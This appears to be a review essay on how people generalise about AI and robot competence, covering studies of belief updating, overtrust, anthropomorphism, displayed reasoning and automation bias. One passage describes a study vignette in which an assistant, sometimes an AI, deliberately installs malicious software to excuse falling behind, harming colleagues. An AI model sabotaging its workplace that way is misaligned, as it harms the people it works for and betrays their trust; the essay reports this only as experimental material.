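A large language model will attempt almost any task a user can put into words, from summarising a doctor's notes to replying to a customer, and nobody can test it on all of them. Users try a few tasks and guess from the answers how the model would do on the rest. They use those guesses to decide which tasks to give it.

Published test scores are of limited help. Developers report results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, but a business owner who wants help with client emails is unlikely to find a benchmark for that task. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, therefore propose judging a model by how well it does the tasks people choose to give it.

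### Performance on the tasks people choose

In this framework, a user has a belief about how likely the model is to answer each question correctly. After seeing the model answer one question, the user may revise the belief about another. The human generalisation function is the rule that leads from the observed answer to the revised belief. The user then gives the model the questions it seems likely enough to get right, for instance those where the user puts the chance above 90 per cent.

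A model's performance in use is the sum, over all questions x, of h(x) × t(x), where h(x) is the share of the user's requests that are question x, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. An ordinary benchmark fixes h in advance, but in this framework h depends on what the user has come to believe about the model. A model can therefore do badly because it lacks ability or because people misjudge what it is good at.

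Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that get every arithmetic question right. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who tries Model A sees that it can only do arithmetic and gives it nothing else, so it is right 100 per cent of the time. A user who sees Model B solve a multivariable problem concludes, as a teacher would about a student, that it can do the easier calculus as well, and gives it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, Model B is right 67 per cent of the time, even though it does at least as well as Model A on every question.

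The user of Model B is worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. Given 30 questions, ten of each kind, Model A answers ten, all correctly, and leaves the other 20 to the user. Model B answers all 30 and gets 20 right, so it gives ten more right answers than Model A and ten more wrong ones. If the harm from a wrong answer equals the good from a right one, the two models are equally useful.

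Vafa and colleagues prove that the same reversal is possible for any pair of models in which one is never worse than the other, as long as neither gets everything right or everything wrong. Some way of choosing questions will always make the weaker model perform better. The proof doesn't establish whether people choose questions that way, so the researchers ran a survey.

### What one answer changes

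The survey produced 18,972 judgements. Participants first estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two widely used benchmarks and covered school subjects, law, business, and reasoning puzzles selected because they were hard for language models.

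In a pilot with randomly paired questions, people usually didn't change their estimates. This seems sensible, since an answer about a sitcom has little bearing on arithmetic. For the main survey, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to spot pairs that were likely to change someone's mind, and showed participants many more of those. The full data are therefore better evidence of how people generalise than of how often they do it.

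People generalise in fairly similar ways. BERT, a language model, used the text of both questions and whether the first answer was right to predict whether people's beliefs about the second question would change. Given one pair of questions that changed beliefs and one that did not, it identified the pair that did 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A simple rule that used only whether the first answer was right and whether both questions belonged to the same task was right 69 per cent of the time, so people must be responding to more than the subject of a question.

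Failures also seem to change people's beliefs more often than successes do. For randomly chosen pairs of questions, BERT predicted a 46 per cent chance that beliefs would change after a wrong answer and a 32 per cent chance after a right one. One possible reason is that most people already expect the model they are judging to succeed, so they learn little when it does. The difficulty of the questions also matters. A right answer to a simple question about colours was unlikely to change beliefs about a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to, as the projection of human difficulty described by Dreyfuss and Raux would predict.

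Some of the inferences would have been reasonable about a person but were wrong about a machine. After seeing a correct answer to a question about household saving, participants became more confident that the model could work out a short sum with positive and negative numbers. Meta's Llama-2 70B got the saving question right and the sum wrong. It also gave the correct position for one football player after her team swapped positions, but gave the wrong one for her team-mate in an almost identical question. It correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify the clearly immoral act when the options were stabbing someone and taking away a son's games because he had skipped school.

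### Do better models mislead people more?

Vafa and colleagues then checked how well people's beliefs fitted eight models: Alpaca 7B, Mistral Instruct 7B, StripedHyena Nous 7B, Llama-2 in three sizes (7B, 13B and 70B), GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

Their score is higher when the believed chance of success, b, is high for questions the model gets right and low for questions it gets wrong. A right answer adds b to the score and a wrong answer adds α × (1 − b), where α reflects how serious mistakes are. With α at 1, the score suits a user who hands over any question the model has a better than even chance of getting right. With α at 99, it suits a user who wants to be 99 per cent sure before handing over a question, because one mistake cancels the benefit of 99 right answers. The researchers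 divide the total by the highest possible total, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

| How sure the user wants to be | Alpaca 7B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at 50 and 90 per cent, and the worst at 99. Alpaca went from last to first. The researchers conclude that large models can create false confidence, because people see them do well and then trust them with questions the models can't answer.

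A plausible explanation is that a better model gives more right answers, so a person who sees one of its answers usually sees a right one and becomes more optimistic about everything else, including questions the model will get wrong. But the effect is small. When α is 99, nearly all of the score comes from the questions the model gets wrong, and dividing by the highest possible total cancels out the number of such questions. The score therefore roughly measures how much people doubted the model where it was wrong. On those questions, people gave both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60 per cent chance of being right, with GPT-4 only one or two points higher. A user who gave every question to one of the two models would still come to less harm with GPT-4, because it makes fewer mistakes, which the score hardly takes into account.

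The beliefs in this test were also BERT's predictions, for 500 sampled pairs of questions per model, so a gap of a point or two is weak evidence. None of the eight models is newer than GPT-4's generation. Repeating the test with a current model would take fairly little work, because the predicted beliefs depend only on the questions and on which answers are right, but the questions would probably have to be harder to produce enough mistakes to study. Researchers would also need new judgements from people, since Vafa and colleagues expect people to generalise differently as they get to know these systems.

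### One ability behind every skill

In the survey, one answer left most beliefs about other questions unchanged. With longer use, people form an overall impression of a system, and they seem to rely on such impressions more when judging machines than when judging people.

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about the history of art, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of a partner, who was either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of the participants then saw the real scores. The researchers had chosen AI systems that did about as well as the human partners on each topic.

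Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, the family of statistical methods that includes the Rasch model, to infer what participants believed about their partners. These methods can estimate each pupil's ability and each test's difficulty from exam scores, by assuming that the expected score depends on ability minus difficulty. The researchers applied the same calculation to the scores that participants guessed, to estimate how able each participant thought the partner was and how hard they thought each set was for that partner.

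They fitted one version of the model in which the partner has a single ability, and another in which the partner has a separate ability for each of the four topics. The second version also estimates how strongly participants think those abilities are correlated. They then used both versions to predict each participant's last four guesses. For AI partners, the four-ability version typically gave the actual guess a probability of 18 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the single-ability version and 8 per cent for picking a score from 0 to 12 at random. Participants therefore noticed that an AI was better at some topics than at others, but a single general ability predicted their guesses nearly as well.

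Participants also thought that an AI's abilities on the four topics were much more closely linked than a person's, which Kelly and colleagues call a "general intelligence" bias. In fact, scores varied across the topics in nearly the same way for both kinds of partner. The bias affected how participants learned from the real scores. Those whose AI partner had low scores overestimated it overall at first, and after the first round they lowered their guesses on all four topics, even though their first guesses on mathematics and video games had, on average, already been too low. By the last round, their guesses for each topic were still too close to the AI's overall average, so they underrated it where it was strong and overrated it where it was weak.

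Without feedback, participants expected an AI to beat them by 3 points out of 12 and a person to beat them by 0.8. When they thought they had done badly on a set themselves, they lowered their expectations of another person but hardly lowered those of an AI. This fits the school-mathematics experiment, in which how hard a problem was for people affected expectations of ChatGPT less than expectations of a person. Feedback closed much of the gap, but after 16 sets participants still rated a high-scoring AI about 0.6 points above a person with roughly the same scores.

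Trivia topics have a good deal in common, so some carry-over between them is understandable. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested tasks that differ much more. They had 240 US adults work with what looked like a single AI assistant on three tasks, in random order: finding errors in sentences, planning a day trip and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right on three of ten grammar items, six of ten travel items and nine of ten picture items. For each item, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI do it, then saw the right answer and estimated the AI's chance of getting the next one right.

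Suppose one participant finishes the grammar task believing that the AI is right 40 per cent of the time, and another believing 70 per cent. The second would start the next task with an estimate about 9 points higher according to the main analysis, or about 13 points higher according to a simpler one. Temperament could explain some of this difference, because optimists give high estimates throughout. But the AI's accuracy on the previous task also predicted the starting estimate when the researchers left the earlier belief out of the analysis. That accuracy depended on the random order of the tasks, so participants' recent experience must have had some effect of its own.

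Within each task, participants learned slowly. To compare them with Bayes' rule, Biswas and colleagues needed to know how firmly participants held their starting beliefs. Before each task, the researchers asked participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer was right and if it was wrong. Someone who starts at 60 per cent and would drop to about 55 after one wrong answer is treating the starting belief as if it came from ten earlier answers, six right and four wrong, because one more wrong answer would make it six right out of 11.

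Participants' actual revisions were 52 per cent as large as this calculation requires. The person in the example would drop by just under three points after a mistake, instead of the five and a half given by Bayes' rule. Since the calculation starts from what people said they would do, participants changed their minds about half as much as they had predicted. The true shortfall may be smaller, because learning would look slower than it was if people answered the "what if" questions carelessly, and fewer than half of the revisions came with answers that passed the strictest quality checks.

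Carry-over and slow learning make each other worse. A participant who moves from pictures to grammar starts with too high an opinion of the AI and has only ten items to lower it. Meanwhile, that opinion affects the participant's behavior, because people who expected more of the AI handed more items over to it.

### From one system to all of them

People also apply what they learn about one system to others. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) report 13 studies with 3,724 participants on the use of AI in government. People generalised an AI system's failure more broadly than a human official's. For example, an AI system's wrong decision in a welfare programme made people think worse of other systems with similar duties. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people seeing algorithms as more similar to one another than humans are.

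Blame can spread in the same way. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025), some participants read about an assistant that deliberately installed malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind, which got its colleagues into trouble. Others read about an assistant that installed ordinary software and did its job. The assistant was an AI for some participants and a human for others. All participants then rated how likely the assistant and the group it belonged to were to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7.

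In the first experiment, with 720 participants, the misdeed raised the rating of chatbot assistants in general from 2.7 to 3.9, and of human assistants in general from 2.7 to 3.5. The difference between the two increases could be due to chance. In the second experiment, with 684 participants, the assistant was named Ezal, and the groups were all AIs and all humans. An AI's misdeed raised the rating of all AIs from 2.5 to 3.6, while a human's misdeed left the rating of all humans at about 4.1.

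What Manoli and colleagues call a double standard may not have been unfair to AI. Even after reading about the sabotage, people rated AIs in general as less likely to act immorally than humans in general. They already knew that some humans sabotage their employers, so they learned nothing new from one more case. Most of them knew far less about AI, and a single case should count for more when someone has little evidence. The second experiment also differed from the first in several ways (the name, the broader groups, and the fact that everyone rated both groups), so it can't show which difference stopped people from extending the blame from one human to others.

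These ratings concern morals, but people seem to generalize about competence too. In an experiment by Richardson and colleagues, which Biswas and colleagues describe, people who had seen one algorithm make poor predictions were less willing to use other, unrelated ones.

Experience with other systems can also help people understand a new one. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, interviewed 20 people at a university while they used Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot that was new to them. Many assumed that it ran a web search and summarised the results, which was close to the truth. But their experience misled them about its citations, which they trusted, usually without opening the links. The researchers suggest that people at a university are used to citations that support the claim beside them. When one participant asked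 about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, one of the links led to a training course called Sage and Thyme, about how to talk to people in distress.

### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) explains why even a system's average accuracy over thousands of questions can mislead, just as a few answers can. A "jagged" system succeeds at one task and fails at another that looks similar or easier. Management consultants ran into this pattern when AI improved their work on some tasks and made it worse on others.

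Gans compares such a system to a bridge. The pylons are tasks the system has mastered, and between them it works out answers from the nearest tasks it knows. Suppose half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, so the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20 per cent of the way on short spans and 80 per cent on long ones, so the span under their feet is on average 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres long. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Long gaps take up more room, so a user with a randomly chosen task is more likely to land in one.

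In the mathematical version, tasks lie along a line and the right answer changes unpredictably from one point to the next. In a gap of length X, the expected squared error at distance d from one end is d(X − d)/X. It is zero at the pylons and largest halfway between them, and it averages X/6 over the whole gap. If a right answer is worth 1 to the user, and the error is subtracted from that, the bridge gives these results:

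- If the user goes by the average span of 5 metres, the expected error is 0.83, and using the system for everything seems to bring a gain of 0.17 per task.
- In fact the error averages 6.8/6, or 1.13, so using the system for everything brings a loss of 0.13 per task.
- A user who can tell the spans apart and uses the system only on the short ones gains 0.67 on a fifth of the tasks, or 0.13 averaged over all of them.

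Better systems have more pylons. If the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, every error is half as large, and using the system for everything now brings a gain of 0.43 per task. But the user still spends 80 per cent of the way on the long spans, where the average error is four times as large as on the short ones. Gans uses this to explain why systems still fail in surprising places while their benchmark scores keep rising.

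The model is theoretical and uses no data on real systems or users. The gap between 0.83 and 1.13 arises because the average of 5 metres counts every span once, however many tasks fall on it. A benchmark that sampled tasks in proportion to how often users meet them would give the correct average. But to turn the loss into a gain, users would still need to know which spans were short. They can learn this by trial and error, but Gans shows that learning is slow when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. In those cases, a result from one task is little help in predicting results on any but the most similar tasks. People who think a machine has one general ability will draw much wider conclusions from it.

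### When generalising is reasonable

A model that beats another on one test usually beats it on many others, because more training and computing power improve most skills together. Someone who doesn't know whether a system is strong or weak can therefore learn something about it from how it does on almost any task. Biswas and colleagues treat it as rational to ignore how the AI did on the previous task when starting a new one, which is too strict for real systems.

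How much people should infer from one task about another depends on how strongly the skills are correlated. If accuracy on two tasks has a correlation of 0.3 across the systems a person might meet, a system that is 10 points better on one task should be expected to be roughly 3 points better on the other. Participants carried over about that much. This inference didn't help them in the experiment, where the script fixed the AI's accuracy on each task, but they could not have known that. The trivia experiment is better evidence of a bias, because people and machines had nearly the same pattern of scores and participants still saw the machines' abilities as more unified than people's.

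This kind of evidence mostly shows how strong a system is overall. Once a user knows a system is strong, another well-written email gives them almost no new information about its arithmetic, though it does give them more reason to expect that the next email of the same kind will be good. But tasks that look alike to a reader may differ for the model, as the two questions about the football team show, so even on a similar task, the output is worth checking if a mistake would be serious.

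Generalising from one product to another makes most sense when both run on the same model. Seymour and colleagues point out that companies adjust a small number of models and sell them under many names in a vast range of apps. Two products that share a model may well share a fault, so a user who finds it in one has good reason to look for it in the other. Sharing a model is a better reason to generalise than two officials having the same job title. However, products often don't show users which model they run on.

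## Does a human-like manner make a machine seem more capable?

People were responding to machines' human-like manner long before language models existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program looked for keywords in what the user had typed, changed words such as "my" to "your", and returned the user's own words as a question. If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on". Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Some users insisted that it understood them.

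Modern chatbots behave in far more ways that could seem human. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, sorted such behaviours in ChatGPT's answers into 17 types, including apologies, empathy, enthusiasm and phrases such as "I think". They interpreted the answers generously, counting even "I see" as a reference to having a body, so the list covers behaviours that users might see as human, whether or not they do.

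We can't tell from Weizenbaum's stories whether people thought ELIZA was good at anything. In the 1990s Byron Reeves, Clifford Nass and their colleagues at Stanford University measured people's reactions more carefully, in experiments known as "Computers Are Social Actors". In one, a computer taught participants some facts and tested them, and participants then rated how well it had done. They rated it higher when they gave their ratings on that same computer than on another computer or on paper. People are similarly kinder about a teacher when the teacher is the one asking. Yet participants denied that they would be polite to a computer.

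Nass and Reeves explained this as a mindless response. Language, turn-taking and a familiar role such as teacher trigger habits people formed with each other, and they respond without considering whether a computer has feelings to hurt. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, distinguish this automatic response from anthropomorphism, which they define as intentional. The response may also wear off. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, cite a recent replication with ordinary desktop computers that found narrower effects, perhaps because the machines were no longer new to people.

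The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that people anthropomorphise a thing for three reasons: it looks or behaves like a human being, especially if they don't know how it works; they need to understand or predict it; or they want company. All three can easily apply to a chatbot, but the theory doesn't imply that the chatbot will seem more capable, because human beings vary enormously in ability. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that there are many people one would not ask to calculate a dose of medicine.

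### Following a robot

A robot's body also gives people cues about what it can do. A camera suggests that it can see, a hand that it can grip, and a face that it can deal with people. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* that people trust a robot more when its features seem to fit the task. If so, a face should matter more when a robot is judging someone's intentions than when it is sorting images.

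A robot's manner sometimes seems to affect trust more than its performance does. In an earlier experiment that Holbrook and colleagues describe, one robot made an obvious mistake and reacted to it with a human-like face and voice. Participants found it more trustworthy than a neutral version that made no mistake. A robot's physical presence may also influence people. In another experiment, people were more willing to follow odd instructions, such as throwing books in the bin, from a robot in the room than from one on a screen, although not every study has found such an advantage.

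The best-known case of people following a robot has little to do with human looks. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide participants to a meeting room, which it did badly for half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot pointed to a different exit from the door participants had come in by. All 26 followed it, including those who had just seen it lose its way. Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, that his team had not expected this.

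The robot was a wheeled machine with lit-up arms and the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. Participants may have deferred to the label, and it would be sensible to assume that a building's emergency robot knows the exits. But the robot had already failed at finding its way, which was what they needed it to do. They seem to have ignored that failure, even though people in the experiments on generalising often drew conclusions from one failure about tasks only loosely related to it. The experiment did not compare the robot with an illuminated sign or a human guide, so we don't know whether people would have followed those just as readily.

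People may also follow a robot for reasons other than trust. The review *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* describes a study in which participants followed a robot's instructions partly because they were keen to take part in an experiment. In a game described in *Perception is Only Real When Shared*, participants knew they could take a brick worth the maximum, but a humanoid robot pointed to one they could not see. They took the hidden brick in about 30 per cent of cases. The researchers attribute this to a readiness to trust the robot, but say participants may have been trying to be kind to it.

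### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook and colleagues tested how much people rely on a robot whose advice is worthless. Participants acted as drone operators. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight pictures of possible targets for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with an ally symbol. One picture then came back without its symbol, and they had to say from memory whether it had shown enemies or civilians. After the robot gave its opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

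The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. Its opinions were random and contradicted the participants about half the time. Nobody learned which answers were right.

| | Experiment 1 (135 people at a university) | Experiment 2 (423 people online) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72% | 65% |
| Switched answers when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
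| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or hold back when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |

Tossing a coin would have been right half the time, so when the robot disagreed, the online participants ended up doing worse than chance.

How human the robot seemed made little difference. In the first experiment, some participants met a life-sized humanoid and others saw it projected on a screen. Those who met it rated it slightly more intelligent (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.9) but were no more likely to follow its advice. The second experiment compared three robots on a screen: the humanoid with its gestures and facial expressions, a plain machine with a camera that spoke the same lines, and the same machine giving its opinions only in a text box. When the robot disagreed, participants switched in 67.9, 68.9 and 65.1 per cent of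 cases respectively. Talking may have added about three percentage points, but a human-like body added nothing more. Participants gave the three robots similar ratings for likeability and intelligence.

This was a weak test of human-likeness, because participants rated the humanoid only slightly more human-like than the silent machine (2.6 out of 5 versus 2.3), perhaps because even the silent one had introduced the task aloud. The robot's perceived ability mattered more. Participants who rated it more intelligent switched more often, whichever robot they had met.

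Participants could in principle have worked out that the robot was guessing from how often it disagreed with them, but only if they knew how good they were at the task themselves. If their mistakes and the robot's were unrelated, someone who believed they were right 55 per cent of the time would expect a robot that was right 90 per cent of the time to agree with them in 54 per cent of trials (0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1). This person should therefore expect even an excellent adviser to disagree with them almost half the time. Someone who knew they were right 72 per cent of the time would expect the same robot to agree in 68 per cent of trials, and might start to doubt it if it disagreed more often. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own only 2.9, so much of their apparent overconfidence in the robot may have come from underestimating themselves.

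*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) included human advisers, which these experiments lacked. Sixty-two US military cadets worked for three months with either a human assistant or a Furhat, a talking robot head with a projected face. They then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war. After giving a first answer, they received written advice to minimise total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing the civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer, as did ten of the 21 with a human one. When the same adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of these 30 changed again.

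The two advisers had nearly the same influence, but with groups this small, the true difference could be 25 percentage points in either direction. Every cadet received advice before answering again, so the figures also don't show how much of the change was due to the advice. And since the dilemma has no agreed right answer, a cadet who followed the robot wasn't necessarily relying on it too much. Holbrook's task is better for measuring over-reliance, although it was a simple memory game, very unlike real targeting. These robot studies are not fully independent either, since Alan Wagner worked on both the evacuation and the drone experiments. In the talk *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner (2024) still held that people tend to overtrust robots.

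### Seeming kind and seeming able

Trust combines several judgements. Someone may think an adviser is competent but doubt that it is honest or has their interests at heart. Mao and colleagues measured these judgements separately in July 2026. They had 270 US Reddit users read a discussion about vaccines with an AI assistant beside it. The assistant showed either a summary alone or a summary, topic tags and a fact-check. For about half of the participants, it also gave a short rationale headed "Why this analysis".

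Participants who thought the assistant was more human-like also tended to think it cared about their interests, even after the researchers accounted for how intelligent they thought it was (0.34, where 1 would be a perfect association). They did not think it was more capable (0.02). These figures come from one survey taken at one time, so they can't show whether seeming human makes an assistant seem kind. But they suggest that a friendly, human-like manner could raise a general trust score without making people think the machine does better work.

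The cues to the assistant's capability also had limited effects. Participants who saw three functions noticed that the assistant could do more, but the effect on how intelligent it seemed was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The rationale had no detectable effect on perceived intelligence, although about a quarter of those who received it did not report seeing one. The study didn't measure whether anyone relied on the assistant.

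Describing a machine in human terms doesn't reliably raise trust either. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, had 954 people, mostly from South Africa and the UK, choose between pairs of invented products, such as two drones or two shopping assistants. One product in each pair, picked at random, was described with human-like terms, such as verbs of knowing, deciding or telling, and the other more plainly. When asked which product they would trust for their own use, participants chose the one described in human-like terms 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51 per cent. With that many choices, a large overall effect on trust is very unlikely.

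Some products were exceptions. Across two rounds of the study, participants preferred the human-like descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants. They preferred the plain descriptions of drones in the first round but not in the second. With so many comparisons, some differences will appear by chance. Many participants also seem to have based their choices on what the product did. One, for example, was more willing to trust AI to transport goods than to transport people. Plain wording can also mislead people. A participant who read that an email assistant was "powered by automatic pattern matching" trusted it with their data more than "any AI", apparently without realising that the assistant was AI.

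In four experiments with 2,702 people, Pauketat and colleagues described an AI as autonomous, able to feel, both or neither. Each capacity made people see more of a mind in the AI, including more ability to think. But describing it as autonomous also made AI in general seem more threatening, so a machine that seems autonomous may attract some users and put off others.

People may also expect so much from anything called AI that the way it is described makes little difference. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Kloft and colleagues in which participants did better at a task when they wrongly believed that an AI was helping them, even when the AI had been described negatively.

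### Explanations and displayed reasoning

Many language models now write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Writing it helps a model reach right answers, but the text may not describe the process that produced them. Products often show users a version of it, usually a summary. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether seeing this text helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

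In one study, 125 people who had finished high school each saw eight questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, four right and four wrong. Participants mostly couldn't solve the questions themselves, and they earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong. They were in five groups of 25, which differed in what appeared beside the answer.

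| What participants saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60% | 54% |
| The full chain of thought | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

The figures only partly support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers, whether right or wrong. The full chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The one-sided argument raised both, but only by four points for wrong answers. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements by 25 people, so differences of a few points could easily be chance, including the seven-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers when people saw arguments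 for and against.

The best display also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people accepted answers at the same rates from an AI that was right 90 per cent of the time, those who saw the full chain of thought would judge 72 per cent of the answers correctly. Those who saw arguments for and against would judge 66 per cent correctly, because they would reject more of the right answers.

Participants' reactions to explanations they found helpful are better evidence of persuasion. They accepted 87 per cent of answers when they found the chain of thought helpful and 36 per cent when they did not. The published figures imply that the AI was right in about 55 per cent of the first set and 44 per cent of the second. Participants treated a chain of thought they found helpful as a strong sign that the answer was right, but it was at best a weak one. Some may have called an explanation helpful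 because they had already decided to accept the answer, so the figures can't show that the explanation changed their minds.

Participants were also poor judges of where an explanation came from. A different model had written the one-sided argument after the AI answered, to defend that answer. Participants still said in 83 per cent of cases that the argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57 per cent for the chain of thought.

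Lack and colleagues argue that when a machine displays its reasoning, it can mislead people about its wider abilities as well as the answer it gives. Because the steps look like human thinking, people expect the machine's skills to go together as a person's do. A program that detects pneumonia on chest scans may then seem to be a good diagnostician in general, an inference that Lack and colleagues call a fallacy of composition. For people to defer to the machine, they argue, it must also seem to know more than those people do. They trace that impression to the computer's reputation for precision and to decades of claims that AI matches or beats human experts.

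Lack and colleagues argue this but ran no experiment to test it. They draw on other people's research, but some of the links between displayed reasoning and deference rest on anecdote. The experiments with trivia scores and single answers showed that people infer broad competence from narrow success. Participants in those experiments saw no reasoning, so displayed reasoning can't be the only cause, though it might strengthen the inference. The short rationale in the Reddit experiment did not make the assistant seem more intelligent, but a few lines about a summary look much less like thinking than a long chain of thought does. A direct test would show two groups the same correct answer, let only one group see the reasoning, and ask both how well the AI would do at other tasks.

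### Which cues carry information about ability

A cue is evidence of a machine's ability only if it is more common in capable machines than in weak ones, or in right answers than in wrong ones. If a chatbot is polite in 95 per cent of both its right and its wrong answers, its polite answers are no more likely to be right than its impolite ones. The same goes for apologies, enthusiasm and a friendly face, unless the task depends on them, as comforting someone might.

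Fluent writing is harder to discount because in people it is often a sign of knowledge. Someone who can write a clear page about thermodynamics probably knows some physics. Fluency can still distinguish a working language model from a very weak one, but not a fluent model's good answers from its bad ones. Palod and colleagues note that false answers often match true ones in tone and fluency. A written explanation has the same limitation if the model can produce an equally convincing one for a wrong answer. Its value as evidence comes mostly from the steps that the user can check.

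A robot's equipment and a product's list of functions partly show what the machine can attempt. A robot without a camera or another sensor, for example, can't detect an obstacle. But people can't tell from a camera how well the software interprets its images, or from a "fact-check" button how often the checks are right.

A machine's results on the same kind of task are much better evidence of its ability, if the user learns which were right. Holbrook's participants never learned this, whereas half of the people in the smoke-filled corridor had seen their robot guide them badly. Contradictions within an answer can also help when the user doesn't know the truth, because conflicting statements can't both be right. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, both right and wrong, but inconsistencies in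 the explanations made them rely less on the wrong ones.

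## When do people follow a machine that is wrong?

People have little reason to keep checking a machine that is usually right, so they may not be looking when it fails. Researchers who studied pilots in the 1990s called the resulting errors automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues distinguish two kinds in *Automation Bias*. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not point it out.

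A radiologist makes a commission error if a program marks a harmless shadow on a mammogram and she orders a biopsy she would not otherwise have ordered. She makes an omission error if the program marks nothing and she misses a tumour she would have found alone. An experiment can show what people would have done without the program only if it also has people do the same task unaided, and many experiments on automation bias do not include this comparison.

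### The flight simulations

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that did include an unaided group. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said that the map and gauges were always right.

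There were 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The published averages give this picture, with the last figure for the unaided group on wrong instructions worked out by subtraction:

| Events | Number | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
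| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. The aided group also followed the aid's six wrong instructions 65 per cent of the time, although a correct gauge or map was on the same screen. Almost a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

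The aided group did better overall, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the results as a warning about modern cockpits. With the aid, people got 11 more events right where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. If their behavior had stayed the same, the aid would have had to fail on about a fifth of all events before it did more harm than good. This calculation treats every event as equally important, though, and in a real cockpit one missed engine fire could outweigh many routine successes.

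The students were not pilots and had little at stake beyond course credit, so Mosier and colleagues gave professional pilots similar opportunities for error in simulated flights. The pilots also made both kinds of error.

### Why people stop checking

The simplest explanation is that checking takes effort. Before pressing a button as instructed, someone who checks has to find the right gauge, read it and decide what to do if it contradicts the instruction. Skipping the check usually has no bad consequences, so the habit grows.

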